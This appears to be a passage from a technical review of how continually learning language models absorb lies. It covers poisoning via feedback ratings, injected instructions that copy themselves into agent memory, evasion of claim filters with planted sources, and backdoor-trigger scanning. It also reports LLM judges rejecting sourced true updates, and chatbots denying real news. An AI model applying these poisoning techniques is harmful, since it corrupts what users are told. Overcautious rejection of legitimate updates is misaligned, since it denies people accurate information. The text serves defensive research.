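Before training, the model chose the false statement about the animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score of 51% could mean the model had become unsure whether the animal existed rather than convinced that it did. The result for financial news is harder to explain this way. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so that test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

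The planted facts mostly failed to appear in answers to open questions, which are closer to normal use. Hillel and colleagues found no effect with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were malicious. With 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, 16% of the answers contained the planted content. They suggest that the insecure code was easier to plant because the model could already write it, and training only had to make it do so more often.

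Adding ordinary ratings didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and so didn't counteract it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on small open models, diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect.

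The training method mattered more than Hillel and colleagues suggest. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false option in 11% of two-choice tests and gave it in 5% of open answers. These rates are far below the 51% seen with KTO, though the researchers call the results comparable. They created the feedback logs themselves rather than rating answers through a live service, and they couldn't test commercial providers' safeguards. A provider could, for example, limit how many ratings it uses from one account, or discard ratings when the user's prompt supplied the answer.

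The study shows that a few hundred ratings can shift a small model's preferences, and that the shift persists when the attacker's prompt is gone. It is much weaker evidence that one user could make a commercial chatbot tell everyone that Helen Frist is mayor. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that attackers could also use ratings to spread biased answers, but presents this as a possible threat, not an experimental result.

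### Training text that the model writes itself

An injected instruction can bypass the usual loss mask when a model writes its own training data. A system such as SEAL might read the kettle page, write notes on it, and train on those notes. If it copies the instruction into the notes, the instruction counts toward the loss. The notes may also omit where the instruction came from and that human readers couldn't see it.

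Notes that give the right time for the reception and also praise the kettle could still receive SEAL's full reward. Similarly, Boisvert and colleagues' agents could leak information and still complete their tasks. A developer could reduce the risk by having a separate model check the notes for commands without access to the original page. Rewriting alone may also remove some commands, as it did in Graf and colleagues' tests, although most of the false claims remained.

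Context distillation trains a student model to match a teacher that has extra text in its prompt. This could turn an injected instruction into unconditional behaviour. If the extra text is the kettle page and the teacher obeys the instruction in it, the student is trained to recommend the kettle without having the page in its prompt. This would be the last case in the table of what updates learn.

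Researchers are developing such methods for legitimate purposes. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a way to permanently encode a prompt's instructions in the weights, and *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly train on lessons from their own experience. No experiment seems to have traced a hostile instruction from a web page, through notes or distillation, into a model's later behaviour.

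Test-time reinforcement learning updates a model on the prompts it is currently answering, without first storing and selecting conversations. It rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that mixing harmful prompts into this process can strengthen either safe or harmful tendencies, depending on the model. If a model usually obeyed an injected instruction, the same kind of reward could make it obey more often.

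### Whether a data label survives training

A common defence puts markers around text from websites and tools, and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. Wang and colleagues tested these markers on a Qwen model that had learned from approving users. Unauthorized actions fell from 95% to 37.5%, and the model still completed every authorized task. The original model had never taken an unauthorized action in this test, with or without markers, so the defence only partly reversed the effect of the training.

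They used the markers only in the test. If the developer also keeps them in the training examples, their effect should depend on how the model responds to marked commands in those examples. Examples in which it ignores the commands would strengthen the defence, but an example in which it obeys one would teach it that the markers don't matter. If the developer strips out the markers and trains on the page as a plain document, the training text no longer shows which parts were marked.

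Even a marker that stays in the text may not protect the model from false content. Slocum and colleagues' models recognised the warnings on false documents but still learned many of the claims. Leaving the page's tokens out of the loss is more reliable, because training then doesn't directly push the model to memorise them. But the model also learns little from honest pages this way, so a developer who wants it to learn the news can't do this for every page.

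*RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that makes the distinction part of the training target. The developer takes 10,000 records of an agent's work and inserts an injected instruction j into the tool outputs in about half of the training cases. A frozen copy of the model provides the target from the clean record x:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x,j)\;\longrightarrow\;p_0(y\mid x)$$

This is context distillation in reverse. The student sees extra text that the teacher doesn't, and learns to answer as if the text weren't there. The developer can build these examples because they know where they put the instruction. In real pages, nobody has marked the injections, and a clean version of the page may not exist.

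A developer would also have to check that the resistance lasts. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-OSS-120B obeyed strangers' instructions in 27.5% of tests after 24 updates and in 75% after 32. A model that passes a safety test before release could therefore fail the same test soon after it starts learning from users.

### Poisoned memory and poisoned weights

Many agents learn by keeping notes instead of changing their weights. According to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), updates of this kind take little compute and take effect immediately. They also let injected text outlast a session without any training. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), ordinary injected instructions disappeared as new messages pushed them out of the agent's limited memory. An instruction that made the agent keep copying it forward was still in memory after more than 20 rounds.

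Memory poisoning doesn't require an attacker either. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies how everyday conversations can corrupt what a personal agent remembers. When Wang and colleagues let agents write reusable instructions for themselves, 12 conversations with approving users raised GPT-OSS-120B's rate of unauthorized actions from 4.7% to 53.5%. Weight updates raised the same model's rate by less, so learning through memory isn't necessarily safer than learning through weights.

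An injected instruction is easier to remove from an agent's stored memory than from its weights. One of the agents' notes told them to carry out every instruction they found in a file, and a person could read that note and delete it. Deleting every copy restores the agent's earlier behaviour without retraining, but there may be many copies. The Zombie Agents attack left about 240 in one long-term database. An operator can't find a disposition learned into the weights by searching for a sentence, and has to return to an earlier version of the weights or train the behaviour away.

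The advantage disappears if the operator trains on conversations that the poisoned memory has influenced. Suppose an assistant stores the kettle instruction, recommends the kettle for a week, and is then trained on that week's answers. Deleting the note removes the instruction from future prompts but doesn't undo what the model learned from those answers. To repair the weights, the operator needs a record of which conversations used the note and which training updates included those conversations.

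## Tests that decide which claims may be learned

A bad update is hard to undo, so a developer might prefer to check each claim before the model trains on it. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested five such checks in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, an unreviewed preprint from October 2026.

| Test | What it measures | When a claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Novelty | The current model finds the claim improbable |
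| Prior gap | Contradiction | The original model doesn't strongly prefer another answer |
| Verifier | A judge's verdict | A judge, human or model, approves the claim |
| Regression test | Damage to other knowledge | The updated model still knows unrelated facts |
| Evidence route | Agreement with a source | A trusted source gives the same answer |

None of the tests measures truth directly, so a true claim can fail any of them and a lie can pass.

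### The claims and the models

Metales and Grabenheinrich gave small models a stream of one-sentence claims, some about real things and some about 120 invented people. Each invented person had a birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport, which made 600 facts. They presented 400 of these truthfully and gave the other 200 wrong values to create a pool of lies. The claims about real things came from CounterFact, an editing benchmark that pairs true facts with false alternatives.

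| Type of claim | Illustration | Number in a run with 30% lies | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True new fact | An invented woman plays the cello, and she does | 400 | Learn |
| Lie about an invented person | An invented man comes from Lima, but his birthplace is Oslo | About 85 | Reject |
| Lie about a known fact | The Space Needle is in Chicago | About 85 | Reject |
| Legitimate update | A statement like the one above, but true in the experiment's world | 100, in the later experiments | Learn |

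For the legitimate updates, the researchers took more false alternatives from CounterFact and declared them true for the experiment, rather than using real news. They used only facts for which the model already preferred the true answer to the false one.

The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each claim appeared twice in a shuffled stream, which the system processed 16 claims at a time.

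1. The tests in use select which of the 16 claims to learn.
2. In most versions, a LoRA adapter trains for eight steps on those claims and on 32 that the system accepted earlier. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on some known facts close to the original ones.
3. If a regression test is in use and finds damage, the system restores the previous adapter.

A model has absorbed a lie about an invented person if it ranks the false value above the other 11 to 17 values for that attribute, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. It has absorbed a lie about a known fact if it now ranks the false answer above the true one. The researchers also counted how many of every 1,000 training claims were lies, because a model can train on a lie without absorbing it.

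### The same decision for Okoro and Frist

Surprise is the average negative log-likelihood again, this time over the answer's tokens only. If x is the beginning of the sentence, y is the claimed answer and m is its number of tokens, then

$$s_\theta(x,y) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{m}$$

Here p_θ(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Surprise is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The system treats a claim as new if its surprise is above 1 nat per token, which for a single-token answer means a probability below 37%.

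The prior gap compares the claim with ŷ, the answer that the original model would have given:

$$g = s_{\theta_0}(x,y) - s_{\theta_0}(x,\hat y)$$

The system holds back a claim if g is at least 6. For single-token answers, this means that the original model's own answer is at least 400 times as probable as the claimed one. The test uses the original weights θ₀. An earlier version used the current weights, but it held back 46% of true claims because the model became overconfident about patterns it had just learned.

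Suppose the original model assigns a fairly high probability to Joan Pell being mayor of Dunmarsh, but only a low probability to its top answer for who runs the library. The values in the table are invented and are in nats per token.

| Claim | Surprise of the claim | Surprise of the model's own answer | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okoro is mayor (true) | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8 | Hold back |
| Frist is mayor (false) | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8 | Hold back |
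| Reeve is the librarian (true) | 6 | 4 | 2 | Let through |
| Lund is the librarian (false) | 6 | 4 | 2 | Let through |

All four claims are surprising enough to count as new, so a system that relied on surprise alone would learn them all. The prior gap blocks the lie about the mayor, but it also blocks the news. It lets through both claims about the librarian because the model has no firm answer that either one contradicts.

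### What a surprise filter absorbs

A simplified version of SuRe, which selects surprising texts for replay, used surprise as its only test. With this system, the smallest model learned 99% to 100% of the lies about known facts and 68% to 86% of the lies about invented people, depending on the share of lies in the stream.

A model might absorb most lies however the system selects its training claims, so these figures don't show that surprise caused the problem. Metales and Grabenheinrich therefore compared the surprise filter with a random selection of the same size. Lies made up about the same share of the training claims with both methods, 254 per 1,000 for surprise and 257 for random selection. Both are close to the share of lies in the whole stream, since true news surprises the model too. But the surprise filter almost always selects a lie about a known fact, which random selection sometimes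 skips. As a result, the model absorbed 99.5% of these lies with the surprise filter and 88.9% with random selection, even though it trained on 86 fewer claims per run with the filter.

When the model completed the original prompts freely, it also stated 98% of the lies about known facts, compared with none before training. Rewording the questions weakened the effect. Across the systems the researchers tested, models gave the learned answer to 39% to 41% of reworded questions about new facts and 3% to 37% of those about the lies. A model that absorbed a lie in this study therefore did not necessarily believe it, in the sense of using it in related reasoning.

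### How well the prior gap separates claims

Suppose three lies have gaps of 9, 7 and 5, and three true claims have gaps of 8, 4 and 2. The lie has the larger gap in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and a true claim, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A threshold of 6 would hold back two lies and one true claim, while a threshold of 8.5 would hold back one lie and no true claims. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it isn't the share of claims that a system decides correctly.

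The AUC of 0.83 mentioned earlier for separating lies about known facts from true new facts came from the smallest model. The next table shows how often a test based on that model's gap would hold back each kind of claim.

| Threshold | Lies about known facts | True new facts | Lies about invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| 6 | 76% | 27% | 29% |
| 8 | 54% | 14% | 14% |

The test holds back lies and truths about invented people at about the same rate, with an AUC of 0.49. It also can't separate lies about known facts from legitimate updates. In later runs, it held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates, consistent with the earlier AUC of 0.53. Since the researchers chose which false alternatives to declare true, no test that used only the claim and the model could have done much better than chance.

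The original model's confidence in the first token of its own answer is a simpler measure that ignores the claim, yet it separates lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the gap does. Its AUC is 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88 in the three models, compared with 0.83, 0.82 and 0.78 for the gap. The gap therefore seems to detect mainly that the model already has an answer.

Even so, the gap alone, without any judge, reduced the share of lies about known facts that the model absorbed from nearly all to 24%. Running it before a judge cut the number of claims the judge had to check from about 661 to 374 per run. However, about 180 claims per run were still on hold at the end, and Metales and Grabenheinrich didn't measure how much work it would take someone to review them.

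### Judges that reject too much

When the researchers gave the model the right verdict on every claim, it learned 86% of the new facts and kept 98% of its old ones, compared with 80% and 93% when it relied on surprise alone. With simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time, the model absorbed nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others, so its resistance to lies depended on the judge's accuracy.

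A reliable judge accepts few lies and most truths. Metales and Grabenheinrich call the first property safety and the second coverage. Safety alone is easy to achieve. *MemPoison* (2026), which tests defences for agents' stored memories, includes a baseline that blocks all the attacks by rejecting every new entry. This also blocks all the harmless entries, and accuracy after a legitimate update is only 2.2%.

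Real judges were closer to this baseline than the simulated ones. Metales and Grabenheinrich used two open models as judges, Microsoft's phi4 with 14 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with three billion. Each prompt contained the claim and, for some claims, a sentence from a trusted source, which the prompt described as correct. The table gives the share of each type of claim the judges accepted.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
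|---|---|---|
| True new fact, source given | 99% | 65% |
| Legitimate update, source given | 30% | 40% |
| True new fact, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update, no source | 4% | 1% |
| Lie about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was similarly cautious in an earlier experiment without updates. It approved about two of the roughly 170 lies in each run but rejected almost every true claim that had no source, so the model learned only 51% of the new facts.

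The prompt may have contributed to this caution. It instructed the judge to be a strict fact-checker and to answer only "True" or "False", which left no option for uncertain claims. A developer who added one could send those claims for further checks instead of treating them as lies.

The judges' rejection of sourced updates is more worrying, because they put their own knowledge above evidence the prompt told them to accept. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found the same tendency in several larger models. They had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, and then again against a different reference. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible alternatives. Half the answers matched the reference, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

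| Judge | Science questions, original / random reference | FreshQA questions, original / plausible reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% / 36.2% | 98.8% / 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% / 49.8% | 98.0% / 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% / 85.2% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% / 95.3% | 100.0% / 99.7% |

The results for GPT-5 and the reasoning model suggest that newer judges would accept more sourced updates than phi4 did. A new mayor is also closer to a plausible replacement than to a random replacement. But model size alone didn't help, and neither did asking the judges to reason step by step. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges follow a reference when grading, not whether they would approve a claim for training.

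Chatbots have rejected real news in the same way. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts that reporters from Wired asked several chatbots about it hours later. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web when asked the same question and answered correctly. CJR concludes that the system that decides when to search was at fault, since the company is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. If a continual learner had relied on ChatGPT's first answer to judge the news, it would have rejected the news as a lie.

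An attacker with a copy of the original model can calculate the prior gap for each planned lie and send only those below the threshold. About 23% of the lies about known facts fall below it. Of these, phi4 approved 11.5%, nearly twice its rate for all lies about known facts, so lies that pass the gap test may also be harder for a judge to spot. The evidence is thin, because the 11.5% is only 11 lies. An attacker can also look for lies that a judge will accept, but Metales and Grabenheinrich didn't test an attacker who did both.

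### Why regression tests miss lies

A regression test checks the model after it has learned a group of claims. Metales and Grabenheinrich used up to 200 known facts unrelated to the claims in the stream. For fact i, let d_i be the fall in the model's preference for the true answer over a false one since the start. After n facts, the test calculates

$$\Lambda_n = \frac{n\,\delta}{v}\left(\bar d-\mu_0-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

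Here d̄ is the average of the falls measured so far, v is their variance, μ₀ is the fall expected from harmless training, and δ is the additional fall that counts as damage. Training on streams without lies gave values of 0.446 for μ₀ and 0.203 for δ, in nats per token. Λ is positive when the average fall is above about 0.55. The system restores the previous adapter if Λ reaches 2.77, accepts the new one if Λ drops to −1.56, and otherwise checks more facts.

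The test slowed learning without filtering out the lies. The table shows results with simulated judges when 30% of the stream was lies.

| Judge's accuracy | Lies among learned claims, with / without the test | New facts learned, with / without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.0% / 22.2% | 46% / 60% |
| 70% | 14.7% / 15.3% | 40% / 67% |
| 80% | 10.2% / 9.8% | 63% / 71% |
| 90% | 5.3% / 5.3% | 79% / 80% |

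If 15% of the accepted claims are lies, a group of 16 accepted claims contains two or three lies and about 13 truths. Restoring the old adapter discards all 16, which leaves the proportion of lies unchanged. The test also can't identify the lies, because learning that the Space Needle is in Chicago barely affects the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that questions closely related to each claim might work better, but they didn't try this.

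Clemente and colleagues found almost the opposite in GPT-2, where training on contradictions destroyed most of the unrelated facts. The repeated training on earlier claims and the penalty for changing known facts may have prevented such damage here. But even if lies caused detectable damage, legitimate updates would probably cause it too. Systems that learned most of the 100 updates kept about five percentage points fewer of their other known facts than systems that learned few. A stricter regression test might therefore reject the news about Okoro along with the lie about Frist.

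Other gates also limit forgetting rather than check truth. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, put a gate between each newly trained LoRA adapter and the model it will merge into. If ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights, f measures the forgetting it causes and ε is the most forgetting allowed, the gate looks for the largest α such that

$$f(\alpha\,\Delta W)\leq\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha_{\min}\leq\alpha\leq 1$$

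It merges the whole update if α can be 1, scales it down if α must be smaller, and rejects it if even the minimum α causes too much forgetting. Hoy and Celik tried three measures of forgetting: the drop in correct answers, the loss of confidence, and the KL divergence from the original model. In sequences of eight updates to Qwen2.5-7B, the drop in correct answers worked best, although they reported the better of two evaluations for each measure.

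The gate measures forgetting on claims learned in earlier updates. If one of those claims was a lie, the gate would count forgetting it as damage and could therefore weaken or reject the correction.

Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested a simplified version of this gate. When half the claims in the stream were lies, the gate undid 94 of 100 updates. When 30% were lies, the model learned only 17% of the new facts, but a version trained on every claim without the gate learned only 19%. The lack of replay probably caused most of the poor learning in that case, so the result is weak evidence against the original method.

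### Letting a source overrule the model

The evidence route lets the system learn legitimate updates that the prior-gap test holds back. If a trusted source gives the same answer as a held-back claim, the system learns the claim without consulting the judge. For Dunmarsh, the source might be the council's official list of members.

The table shows results for the smallest model with 30% lies. The simulated judge was right 90% of the time.

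| System | Updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 44 |
| Simulated judge and prior gap | 24% | 60% | 7% | 32 |
| With the evidence route, sources for half the claims | 62% | 72% | 9% | 24 |
| With the evidence route, sources for all claims | 98% | 79% | 11% | 18 |
| phi4 | 19% | 55% | 9% | 23 |
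| phi4, prior gap and evidence route, sources for half the claims | 47% | 54% | 7% | 9 |

The prior gap stopped about three quarters of the updates, and the evidence route recovered them in proportion to the number of sources. The evidence route helped most with phi4, where most of the updates would otherwise have been rejected. The results were similar in the two larger models.

No lie entered through the evidence route in these runs, but the researchers assumed this outcome by never giving a lie a matching source. The runs therefore measure how much true news the route can recover, not how well it resists an attacker.

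Metales and Grabenheinrich then let the attacker plant sources. With sources for half the claims and planted sources for 10% of the lies about known facts, the rate rose from 23 to 35 lies per 1,000 learned claims. With planted sources for 30%, the full system's rate reached 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone, because a planted source lets a lie bypass both the judge and the gap. The model absorbed 29% of the lies about known facts instead of 8%.

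An honest source can also be out of date, such as a council website that still lists Pell. When 30% of the sources for updates still gave the old answer, the model learned 48% of the updates instead of 63%, though it learned no additional lies.

So the evidence route depends on sources that an attacker can't write or imitate. Research on agents' stored memories reaches a similar conclusion. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) warns that a poisoned entry can look exactly like a legitimate one, and recommends recording where each entry came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attackers can fool a system that infers trust from an entry's content, because a confident tone earns a high score. It proposes using the lower of two scores:

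$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

Suppose an anonymous post about Frist scores 0.2 for its origin and 0.95 for its confident, consistent content. Its trust is then 0.2, the limit set by its origin, and better writing can't raise it. The system applies the same limit to anything derived from the post, so a summary by a trusted assistant doesn't make the lie trusted.

*CAPTURE* (2026) reports more encouraging results on telling updates from attacks. It studies personal assistants that must follow real changes in a user's preferences while ignoring planted ones. A system that retrieved the most recent statements followed the user's preferences 85.7% of the time but had a poisoning rate of 51.6%. The proposed system followed them 83.5% of the time, with a poisoning rate of 11.5%. It also outperformed a simple rule that accepted only updates from the user. This problem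 is easier than the one in Dunmarsh because users are the authority on their own preferences, whereas a reader can't settle who won an election by sending a message. The results also come from systems that store notes rather than update a model's weights.

When a claim has no trusted source, Metales and Grabenheinrich propose counting the independent chains of transmission behind it, with copies of one report counted as a single chain. The idea comes from scholars of hadith, the reports about the words and deeds of Muhammad, who judged a report partly by the people who had passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies related methods to systems of several AI agents, and sets aside any claim whose chain includes a rejected source. Nobody has yet tested the counting rule for deciding which weight updates to allow, and an attacker who could make copies look independent would defeat it.

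### Larger models and longer texts

Metales and Grabenheinrich trained models with up to three billion weights, and going from 1.5 to three billion didn't improve the prior gap. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) tested related ideas on Qwen3-14B with whole passages about science. Twenty passages described things the model knew, 20 reported real discoveries made after its training, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods.

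Surprise separated familiar passages from unfamiliar ones very well, but hardly separated true discoveries from falsehoods, whose average surprise differed by only 0.12 standard deviations. Choi then had the model write questions and answers about each unfamiliar passage's background, proposed mechanism and implications, and check the answers against its own knowledge. The model approved every answer for 14 of the 20 true passages and 13 of the 19 false ones that Choi could test.

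The system was supposed to learn more strongly from passages that passed more questions, but this adjustment had no detectable effect. All the unfamiliar passages, including the false ones, entered the training data, but the model's score on questions about the false passages didn't fall in any of the main runs. In some it rose from 42% to about 50%, a difference of only one or two questions.

Choi points out that a model with a mistaken belief will approve errors that agree with that belief, and suggests having models with different training data check one another. This could catch some scientific errors, but it would help less with news such as yesterday's election result, which none of the models would have read about.

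Increasing model size doesn't seem to remove the basic difficulty, but this comparison used only one medium-sized model and 60 passages. Much larger models have more knowledge and are better at reasoning, so they might reject many lies that these models accept. The paper's exact rates for absorbed lies and rejected truths shouldn't be applied to commercial systems. Metales and Grabenheinrich kept the gap threshold fixed for the later runs and both additional models, which makes it less likely that they tuned it to fit the results. They also published code that recalculates the paper's figures from the saved results.

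The study uses single-sentence claims and does not cover satire or injected instructions. A system that reads news would first have to extract the claims from each text. If it read the satirical article as claiming that voters elected a pothole, correctly rejecting that claim might not help, because the model would learn nothing about the joke. If it approved the reception time on the kettle page, it would have to train on that claim alone, because the full page includes the injected instruction.

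### Whether any internal test could tell a lie from news

A test that uses only a model's weights and the text of a claim can't reliably tell whether a claim about events after training is true. For example, either Okoro or Frist might win a mayoral election held after training ends. The model's weights are the same whoever wins, so if it reads "Frist is mayor", the test must give the same result in both cases, and that result is wrong in one of them. A larger model or a better test can't avoid this, because the information that distinguishes the two cases is in neither the weights nor the text.

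This argument rules out a perfect test, but an imperfect one could still be useful. If Okoro had led every poll before training ended, a model could reasonably find his victory more believable than Frist's. Judging claims this way would do better than chance across many elections, although the model would be wrong about upsets. An attacker could also choose lies about close races.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, treat a similar problem in which a retrieved document disagrees with a model's own answer. In the terms used here, if E is the result of a test on a claim that contradicts the model, then

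$$\log\frac{P(\text{update}\mid E)}{P(\text{lie}\mid E)} = \log\frac{P(\text{update})}{P(\text{lie})}+\log\frac{P(E\mid\text{update})}{P(E\mid\text{lie})}$$

The first term on the right depends on how common updates and lies are in the stream. The second term is the test's contribution, which is zero if updates and lies are equally likely to produce the same result. In the later runs with real judges, Metales and Grabenheinrich's streams contained 500 updates and 424 lies about known facts, so 54.1% of these claims were updates. Among the claims that the prior gap held back, about 53.5% were updates, so the test hardly changed the odds.

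The same reasoning applies to systems that trust a document more when it disagrees more strongly with the model. Pham Van and Tran tested one such system, AdaCAD, on documents in which they had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The measured disagreement was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). When the model could have answered correctly by itself, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for about 70% of the false documents, compared with 20% for ordinary reading. A large disagreement is a reason to follow the document under AdaCAD and a reason to keep the old answer under the prior gap, but its size doesn't show which response is right.

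How often contradicting claims are true matters more. Suppose learning a true claim earns one point, learning a lie costs one, and holding a claim back scores zero. If a fraction π of the contradicting claims are true, learning all of them earns an average of

$$\pi-(1-\pi)=2\pi-1$$

For a carefully edited newspaper with π = 0.95, learning gains an average of 0.9 points per claim. For an anonymous forum with π = 0.2, it loses an average of 0.6, so the system should hold the claims back. If learning a lie loses nine points instead of one, learning is worthwhile only when π is above 0.9. Choosing a threshold for the prior gap can't determine π, because π is a property of the stream rather than the model.

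*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found consistent differences in how six models represent facts that can change and facts that can't. A system might use these differences to recognise that Dunmarsh could have a new mayor, but not to find out whether the town had elected one or who it was.

Researchers have also found directions in a model's internal activity that separate true statements from false ones. But *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes this "truth" as agreement with most of the training data. By that standard, "Pell is mayor" would still look true after the election, and Okoro's victory would look false until enough texts reported it. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that these signals also depend partly on how closely a statement resembles the model's pretraining text.

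Results on real fact-checking are mixed. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp drop in accuracy on claims from after the models' training, but *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) finds no such drop for most models and languages. GPT-4o scored 80% on later claims and 73% on earlier ones. It could have done this without knowing about the later events, because a claim's wording can reveal that it is dubious. If most of the later claims were false, a model that rejected nearly everything would also score well. Such a model might reject the news about Okoro too. To test a judge for continual learning, researchers would need equally plausible true and false reports of recent changes, with separate scores for the false reports it accepts and the true ones it rejects.

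## Detecting, removing and avoiding bad updates

Every test on incoming claims lets some lies through, so a developer also needs ways to find and undo bad updates after training. If a model has learned the false claim that Helen Frist is the mayor of Dunmarsh, that belief is hard to find and remove because it has no label and no single location in the weights. A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping facts that change often outside the weights.

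### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a defender can find a backdoor's hidden trigger in a finished model. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The researchers planted backdoors in about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

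The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, inserted each into about 150 test prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. This required roughly 3.6 million answers per model. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it.

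A real defender would probably do worse, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each one where the trigger had appeared in training. The test also produced many false hits. In one Llama model, the median harmless token produced the bad behaviour 53% of the time. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that misbehaves this easily is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

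To separate triggers from false hits, they measured how strongly a small change in the prompt alters the weights' influence on the behaviour. If σ₁(x) is this strength for a prompt x, and x_c is the same prompt with candidate c added, the test uses the ratio

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

A planted trigger tends to bypass the mechanism that normally makes the model refuse, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most false hits and almost none of the triggers. However, the results for triggers are averages over all attacks for each model size, which could hide failures in individual models.

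A false belief has no trigger to find. The attack in the study most like a false belief was meant to make models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up, and it worked in 55% to 100% of tests, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider it their stealthiest attack, because a search over tokens can't find it unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Likewise, a developer who doesn't suspect a lie about Dunmarsh wouldn't know to ask the model who its mayor is.

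General tests may help detect poisoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, changed by up to ten points in poisoned models, while scores on three other standard tests hardly changed. But the researchers compared each model with a copy trained on the same data without the poison, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have. The developer of a continual learner could compare it with yesterday's weights instead, but accurate news also changes a model's answers.

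*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the planted text itself. Models with backdoors tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce them. According to Hughes and colleagues, this approach assumes a single fixed trigger phrase. A scanner like this might also recover a memorized lie about Frist, but nothing would distinguish the lie from the true sentences the model has memorized.

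### Telling a malicious edit from an honest one

Other researchers look for individual facts that somebody has changed. *Has this Fact been Edited?*, a 2024 paper, reports that simple classifiers can reliably recognise an edited fact from the model's internal state and output probabilities. But the defender must already know which fact to check, and the paper leaves open how to tell whether a model contains any edits.

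A continual learner is supposed to change, so a detector has to tell malicious edits from honest ones, not just notice that a fact has changed. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to do this in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*. They made 1,157 edits to each of four models, using three editing methods, and trained classifiers to recognise fact updates, four kinds of harmful edit, and facts nobody had edited. The classifiers' average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.745, where 1 is perfect. Even the best classifier had an error rate of 13.82%.

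We can conclude little about Okoro and Frist from these results. One of the "misinformation" edits makes the model say that cheating on taxes is fine because the government steals from people anyway, while one of the fact updates gives the office held by a politician named Cadwalader Evans. A classifier can tell these apart by tone. A classifier given only the question and the model's answer had an average F1 score of about 0.78, slightly above the average for all the classifiers.

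The classifiers also did well when the edits had failed. One editing method gave Llama 2 13B the intended answer only 2% of the time, yet a classifier scored 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces in the model. But the edited and unedited harmful questions came from different collections, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. The classifiers made many more errors on unedited models. They probably couldn't distinguish a lie about Frist from an honest fact update, since both are plain statements about who holds an office.

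### Going back to earlier weights

The surest way to remove a lie is to restore a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on the lie. This removes the lie and all its effects on the weights, but also everything true that the model has learned since. Metales and Grabenheinrich save their adapter before each group of 16 claims, so they lose at most 16 claims if they notice damage immediately. A developer who notices after a week loses a week of news, or has to train on it again without the bad document.

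Frequent checkpoints take much less storage for adapters than for whole models. At the sizes Hu and colleagues gave for GPT-3, a year of daily copies would take about 13 gigabytes for an adapter and 128 terabytes for the full model. Retraining can also take little computing on a small scale. Metales and Grabenheinrich's smallest model processed its whole stream of claims in 5 to 12 minutes on one laptop graphics processor. Repeating a week of updates to a large commercial model would take far more computing.

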